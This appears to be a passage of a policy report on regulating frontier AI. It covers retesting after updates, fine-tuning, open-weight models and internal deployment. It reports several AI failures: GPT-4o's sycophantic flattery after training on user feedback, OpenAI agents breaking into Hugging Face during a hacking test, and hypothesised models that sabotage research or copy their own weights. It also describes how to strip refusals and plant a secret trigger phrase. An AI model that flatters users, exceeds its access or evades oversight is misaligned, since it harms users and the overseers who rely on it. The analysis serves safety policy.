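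In November Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than its own, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and note that none of the three would override stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have combined a power to block unsafe models with a general override of state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

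Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing before deployment, with voluntary incident reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful systems already in use (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Amodei responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing.

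The most drastic proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause all development of advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill defines advanced AI by the computing power used in training. It is also a blunt response to the shortage of standards, because companies would have to wait until the standards existed.

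Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for legislation on frontier models with some Republican support, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

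## Changes to hosted models after they are tested

A regulator with the power to approve a model would also have to define exactly what it had approved. Evaluators test one version of a model on a given date, with one set of tools, filters and instructions. The developer of a hosted model can replace that version overnight on its own servers, while customers keep using a product with the same name.

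OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI did this by rewriting GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts ahead of every conversation. To know what a test result applies to, a regulator would need to know the model's weights, system prompt, filters and tools, and how much computing power it could use for each answer.

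In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override safety features, so a test of the first version of GPT-4 offered to software developers might reveal little about the version consumers later received. It warned that government testers were open to a "bait-and-switch". In July its report *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, extended the point to customers who fine-tune a model themselves.

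Ordinary maintenance can make a test out of date, even without the deceit that "bait-and-switch" suggests. If testers find that a model can write working attack code, the next version probably can too. A finding that the model cannot do something, or that it refuses to, is much less likely to hold for the next version.

| Change | Who makes it | New weights? | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
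| Update | The developer | Usually | Everything |
| Fine-tuning through the company's interface | A customer, on the developer's servers | Yes, in the customer's own copy | The training data and the copy's answers |
| New tools or surrounding software | The developer, a customer or another company | No | Requests and answers, but not everything the software does with them |
| More computing power for each task | The developer or a customer | No | How much each account uses |

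### Cheap gains in ability

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much ability people could add to a finished model. They reviewed fourteen techniques, including teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and having it produce many answers and pick the best.

Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, and nobody can say whether ten extra points on a maths test are worth more than ten on a knowledge test. The team therefore converted each gain into training compute, the computing power used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and developers would have needed compute C′ to reach that score by training alone, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ divided by C. A gain of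 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, maths and dates, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1 per cent of the compute used in Toolformer's original training. Extra compute at run time could have an even larger effect. A small version of AlphaCode, a programming system, did better with a million attempts at each problem than a version that took about 100 times as much compute to train did with a thousand.

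Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute. At 0.01 to 1 per cent of that, fine-tuning would cost between $5,000 and $500,000, which many more organisations can afford.

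The multiples are rough because the team ran no experiments and relied on published papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. Many of the gains were also narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. The finding that the techniques are cheap is more reliable, because the costs come largely from the sizes of the models and datasets.

The advice was to treat any measured ability as a lower bound and to leave a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before the model reaches the level that testers consider dangerous. Anthropic left such a buffer in 2023 by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. But a developer has to guess how large the buffer should be, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how much several techniques combined would add to a model's abilities. Since late 2024 developers have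 also built longer reasoning at run time, one of the techniques on the 2023 list, into their products as a standard feature.

### Refusals that do not survive fine-tuning

Companies let customers fine-tune hosted models so that, for example, a law firm can have a chatbot that writes in its house style. The customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how fine-tuning affected models' refusals of harmful requests. They wrote 330 such requests in 11 categories, based on what OpenAI and Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" was the share of answers that got a 5.

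"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety" (Qi et al., 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to 1.8 per cent of test prompts before fine-tuning. After it was fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface on ten examples of a model complying with harmful requests, the rate was 88.8 per cent. The fine-tuning cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening of uploaded data did not stop it. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, none of them openly harmful, had nearly the same effect.

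The result for well-meaning customers may matter more, because there are far more of them. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Mixing in examples of refusals lowered the rate in every case, but never to its original level.

*SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, gives a business explanation for this. The provider trains a model once, at great expense, to refuse harmful requests. It does not repeat this training after a customer fine-tunes the model, implicitly assuming that the model will still refuse such requests.

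Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the ten-example figure describes the 2023 interface and may not reflect what a customer could do now. Later work suggests that the underlying weakness remains. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on harmless data, and in every case the models complied with more harmful requests afterwards. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code led to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats the problem as unsolved and reports that existing defences work less well as fine-tuning goes deeper.

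Most of the recent evidence comes from open models, which researchers can examine freely. Fraser and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, but found it hard to compare with the others because OpenAI tells users little about the fine-tuning process and gives them little control over it. So outsiders have good evidence that the problem persists, but rather poor evidence about how well the leading companies now contain it.

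Testing each customer's copy would help, though a determined customer might get round the tests. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that scored 4.2 per cent on their ordinary test, which looks nearly normal, but 63.3 per cent when requests contained a secret phrase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented failure of an update, which involved no attacker and no dangerous new ability. The company made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

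OpenAI builds an update by trying many small training changes separately, then combining the ones that work. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

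The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks and did well on the standard question sets for maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. A small group of users who were given the update seemed to like it.

Some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over their impressions. It says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

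Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a different account of this part, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss the update's sycophancy. Four said that users in the trial were more likely to return to this version every day, which had become an important measure of success inside the company. The two accounts are compatible if the complaint never reached the formal test reports. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's main failure was one of judgement, because its staff had found the problem before the launch.

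OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. Users quickly complained about the model's absurd praise. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch." It said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

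Re-testing did not prevent this. OpenAI re-tested the model, but its tests did not measure what had gone wrong, and it discounted the concerns of people who noticed the problem. An outside evaluator checking for help with weapons or hacking would probably have passed the update.

### When does a change need a new test?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists sensible occasions for retesting a released model, as good practice rather than as a rule. They include a significant update, a new tool such as web search, fine-tuning for a specialist field, and the opening of a fine-tuning interface to customers. It also lists events that the developer did not cause, such as another company's release of better software for running agents, or the discovery of a new way round safeguards.

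Legal and company rules need a more definite threshold, and they have set it in different places. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Almost no customer will reach that threshold, because the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically used less than 1 per cent. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals used only a tiny fraction.

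The Commission treats the original developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers should update their safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. Examples in the code include further training, new tools and more compute at run time. This approach fits the problem better than a compute figure does, but it relies on developers to notice when their own conclusions no longer hold.

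Company frameworks have focused on capability. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published earlier in the same month as the GPT-4o update covered incremental updates if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. An update that made the model more flattering would not have qualified. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as computing power, or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

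American legislators have also struggled to define when a modified model should be treated as a new one. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. California's SB 53 instead requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but it sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. The federal bills that would require review before release face the same difficulty. If one approval covered every version released as GPT-4o, the April update could have gone out without review. If each version needed its own approval, officials would have had to assess five major updates to one company's model in a year, along with all the minor ones.

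A threshold based on compute is easy to check, but it can miss large changes in a model's behaviour, because tiny amounts of training can cause them. A threshold based on behaviour measures these changes directly, but the developer has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. The test results are also noisy. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting point, and its score for complying with harmful requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A small difference between two versions might therefore be due to chance.

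Reviewing models on a fixed schedule avoids disputes over what counts as a change. The EU code calls for a new report on the most capable models at least every six months in most cases, and the June draft of the FRONTIER Act similarly calls for audits twice a year. But OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week of releasing it, so twice-yearly audits would have missed it.

The most workable approach is probably to run light tests after every change and reserve intensive ones for unexpected results. The AI Security Institute is piloting a similar approach. Its light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to manual work, then expert testing that can last several weeks. Even the light tests are too slow for a product that changes every week, unless the developer runs them itself.

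### Monitoring, correction and recall

The developer of a hosted model has a good reply to much of this, because it can monitor, correct and withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that developers who monitor requests and answers, and restrict risky uses, might need smaller safety buffers and less exhaustive testing. The GPT-4o case partly supports this, since OpenAI released the update, recognised the mistake and undid it in less than a week.

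The recall was quick because the fault was obvious and annoyed users, who complained publicly. Someone who gets better help with a crime after an update will not report it, so the developer has to find the problem in its own records, and will find only the problems it searches for. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Even a few days of exposure is a lot when 500 million people are using ChatGPT each week, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

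Going back to an older version is also a safe fix only if that version was sound. OpenAI returned to one from late March, which Altman had included among the updates that made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding, so it again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

Later models seem better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Outside researchers have also found improvements in newer models. Digital Trends counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and notes that the reported links between long conversations and suicides or violence do not establish what caused them.

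OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o completely when it launched GPT-5, but users protested so strongly that it soon restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Some users had come to see the model as a friend or therapist. OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026, six months after a safer default became available.

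## Models whose weights are published

OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day because every copy ran on its own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the file, run it on their own hardware and change it, and the company cannot reliably find out who has done so. Most of the strong open-weight models now come from China, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. OpenAI also published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

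Once a model's weights are published, its developer loses every remedy that works for hosted models. The most obvious is recall, since Moonshot would have no way to make anyone delete a faulty version of Kimi. In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

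The developer also loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. Its filters and account checks are separate from the model and run on its own servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them.

A downloaded copy of a model keeps its refusals, because developers train them into the weights. However, anyone who has the copy can remove them with further training. When Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples, OpenAI could respond by screening users' uploaded training data more strictly, whereas nobody screens what people do to a model on their own machines.

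Any number of people can also modify the model. Re-testing after each change is already hard when one company makes the changes. With an open model, thousands of strangers make changes and have no duty to tell anyone. The American AI Security Act, the bill that would have the National Security Agency review new models, also calls for a review when a developer deploys a model after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk. It is hard to see how officials could apply that to somebody altering a model at home.

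### What a test before publication has to measure

Nobody can correct the model after publication, so testing beforehand has to cover what other people could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise says that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious party "could feasibly modify the model". Developers have usually reported a measure that is much easier to obtain, the share of unsafe requests that the released version refuses.

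Modifying a published model can greatly change its test scores. Human experts score about 20 per cent on OpenAI's set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts. An evaluator who saw only the zero would have learned that the model refused such questions, but not how much it knew about them.

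*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, OpenAI tested it with a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. The test assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a model of this quality from scratch. It also used OpenAI's training software, which a real attacker would not have.

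The researchers trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general ability intact. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with rival open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

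The modified model improved a lot in biology, mostly because it no longer refused requests and could browse the web. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and on that one it led by one point. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points.

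The hacking results barely changed. Every model scored zero in simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. Somebody searching public code for flaws might tolerate that many failures, but an intruder on a live network would probably get caught. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

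That conclusion looks sound for August 2025. The researchers did not put rival open models through the same training, so gpt-oss's lead over them is probably smaller than the scores suggest. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model than they did. An attacker also has years to try, and can use techniques invented after OpenAI ran its tests. The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended for hosted models therefore has to be larger for open ones, though nobody knows by how much.

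Few other testers meet this standard. The AI Security Institute did not try to draw out the open models' full capabilities in its July analysis, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Models that resist modification

Developers could avoid much of this problem by publishing models that stayed safe however people retrained them, if such models could be built. Some researchers have tried to build this resistance into a finished model, while others have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

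In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times better than existing methods applied to finished models. The filtering did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool.

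OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving. This suggests that mild filtering achieves little, but it does not refute the idea behind *Deep Ignorance*, because about half of the material in those datasets remained.

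Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still sell a good office assistant. But the skills needed to break into software overlap heavily with those needed to write it, and many customers pay for models that can write software. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which developers are working hard to fix for commercial reasons.

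### How far open models trail closed ones

Until developers can build such resistance into their strongest models, the main protection is that the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones. Researchers measure the gap by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks, while the AI Security Institute uses its own hacking tests.

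| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The institute's July range comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

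These figures are uncertain. American government testers put another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in May, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while the British institute put it five months behind on the short tasks. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking, since it narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 in the British figures but widened slightly in Epoch's general estimate.

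For an attacker, the lower price of the open models partly offsets their lag. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude may not need the better model.

In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had offered the model as a hosted service since July 16 and had promised to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, so the two governments could warn people before the release of the weights, though they had no power to stop it.

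K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the benchmark's most serious outcome, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

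In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

These results come from a small set of tests, and the simulated network had no one defending it. The assessment reports no attempt to make K3 more dangerous through further training. By the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, the scores are a lower bound on what K3 can do.

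### What the lag means for restrictions on closed models

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from people only until an open model matches them. Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, on June 9, 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match Fable 5's hacking ability between early October 2026 and early January 2027. Even if a government had permanently banned Fable 5 on launch day, the ban would have delayed access to that ability by about half a year.

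The half-year lag between closed and open-weight models is useful if defenders act during it. The AI Security Institute describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. On this view, giving selected defenders early access matters at least as much as restricting access for everyone else.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made the fight over access to Anthropic's strongest models pointless. The Kimi K3 results a month later suggest that this was premature, at least for the hardest kinds of hacking. In April, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever recorded, and the institute warned that the lag it had measured could not be used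 to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

Restrictions might also lengthen the lag, because Chinese developers may depend on distillation, in which they train a model on the answers of the stronger closed models they compete with. A joint report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a closed model that outsiders cannot query is harder to copy. The committee's members favour a tougher policy on China, so the claim needs independent support, but K3's weakness on the hardest tasks is consistent with it.

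The lag is also based on what the models can do when safeguards do not limit them. The public versions of the closed American models have filters that block much of this work. For a criminal who cannot get round those filters, the best open model may already be the most capable one available.

### The case for publishing weights

The strongest defence of open models starts from their marginal risk, meaning the extra harm they make possible beyond closed models and older technology such as search engines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that regulators should judge open models by this measure. Under its framework, an analyst identifies the threat, then works out how much of the risk and how many of the defences would exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of the additional risk and assesses how hard it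 would be to defend against, stating any assumptions. The paper reviewed existing studies of misuse, from bioweapons to phishing, and found the research too limited to establish the marginal risk.

This is a good test, because a chatbot that only repeats information found in any library does not make anyone more able to cause harm. It also keeps critics from assuming that an open model caused every crime committed with it.

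Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits to weigh against the added risk. Researchers can study open models directly, more people get a say in how models behave, and customers depend less on a handful of companies. The AI Security Institute agrees about much of this. It notes that organisations can run open models without sending data to the developer, and can build on a version that no company can change or retire. One of its teams needs access to weights for its safety research.

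In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar position in a report written in response to President Biden's executive order. It recommended that the government should not restrict the publication of weights for now, but should collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The NTIA thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

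OpenAI's own researchers have since pointed out a flaw in the marginal-risk test. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every release passes, but together they can still give the public dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues therefore urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI had found gpt-oss reassuring partly because it performed below o3. In January 2026, less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch's general index, although the margins of error overlap.

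The evidence of added danger is also firmer than it was in 2024. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* carried a report that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Skilled people could already do this, so the model adds speed and a low price. That is still marginal risk by Kapoor and colleagues' definition, and anyone can now download the model.

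Defenders can also download models whose weights are published. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He is probably right about organisations with few technical staff.

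The competition argument for open models has become much stronger. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, customers learned that they could lose access to a hosted model overnight. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. Users were already switching to save money, so the export controls explain only part of the fall. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

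Many of the people making this argument stand to gain from it. In July, technology companies published an open letter opposing the regulation of open-weight models, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the signatories have business interests in open models, and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese ones. The House committee raises a separate concern that customers who escape dependence on American companies may come to depend on Chinese ones. It compares open models to the cheap Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress later paid billions to remove.

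The government has followed the NTIA's advice only in part. CAISI now tests the leading Chinese models, which is the sort of monitoring the NTIA had in mind. But the House committee found that much American use of these models is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how they behave. Officials also have not published the level of danger at which they would move from monitoring models to restricting them.

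### How the law treats open models

The EU AI Act exempts developers from most of its technical documentation requirements if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and details of its architecture. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category.

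That threshold may be too high for the models that matter. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The European Commission can designate smaller models as risky, and newer open models may have exceeded the threshold. However, the Commission's power to order a recall is much less useful for an open model.

California's SB 53 contains no exemption for open models, and its definition of deployment is broad enough to include publishing weights. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues over $500 million. New York's RAISE Act now follows broadly the same approach. Both laws could apply to OpenAI if it published a large enough open model, but a smaller company could publish a dangerous model trained with less computing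 power and have no duties under either.

Federal law does not restrict open models as such, and the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly leave them out, according to The Next Web. The Trump administration has discussed banning particular Chinese models. It has also considered making companies disclose when they use one, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses one for customer service. A House bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and out of the software that agencies buy. These measures might reduce the risk that a Chinese model leaves hidden weaknesses in American systems, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading and using one.

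A rule against publishing weights would face both practical and legal problems. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they are released. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections in case they do.

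The most direct limit on publishing weights may come from China, whose commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the technical thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use some Chinese models as online services, but developers might need a licence to send the weights abroad. The public consultation ran until November 15, and which models need a licence will depend on the final rules.

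## Use of models inside the company before release

A company can keep its best model for its own staff and projects, either for a few months or permanently. Rules that take effect when a company offers a model to the public do not apply during that time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

### What counts as internal deployment

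Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition that covers any system a company makes available only within its own organisation. Most of the team came from Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers.

In internal deployment, a company uses a model to get work done. This differs from training, in which the company changes the model, and from testing, in which it measures the model. Internal deployment also differs from a limited release to selected outsiders, such as the vetted partners who got access to GPT-5.6 in June.

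Some cases are hard to classify. A company that has a model write the code for its successor is deploying that model internally, even if customers can buy the same one. Tests of the product provide little information about this use, because the company's own copy may be able to change training code or use far more computing power than any customer has.

An agent taking a hacking test with a live internet connection can do as much harm to outsiders' computers as an agent the company has put to work, even though the company is only evaluating it. A requirement to test models "before release" also never takes effect for a model the company doesn't intend to release. OpenAI's research model was not meant for release and was taking a hacking test when it attacked Hugging Face.

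All these labels depend on the company's purpose, but the danger depends more on what the model can reach, such as the internet and the company's code and computing power, and on how many copies are running. Stix and colleagues call these a system's "affordances". A rule based on affordances would cover all the hard cases, and officials would not have to argue with a company over whether a run was really a test.

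### The argument against waiting for release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere, and this could happen even during training. AI companies' safety policies had mostly copied the timing of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which are done before the product goes on sale. That timing works for cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer, who cannot be hurt before then.

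Theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A company can stop misuse by cutting off access, but a thief can take a trained model's weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody is using the model. A regulator's power to halt a release would therefore do nothing to prevent theft, and a power to halt internal use would do little.

METR called testing before release likely necessary, but it wanted companies to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast their next models' capabilities, secure the weights, and monitor agents as they work. It asked for published policies on unreleased models and much stronger protection for whistleblowers, since only employees could know whether a company was following its policy.

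Three months later, Stix and colleagues gave reasons to expect the problem to grow. A company that could automate its researchers' work might gain more from doing so than from selling access to the model, and it would not want competitors to have the model. They also expected internal copies to have weaker safeguards, because safeguards often make a model less useful and a company has less reputation at stake when only its staff see the results. AI companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request.

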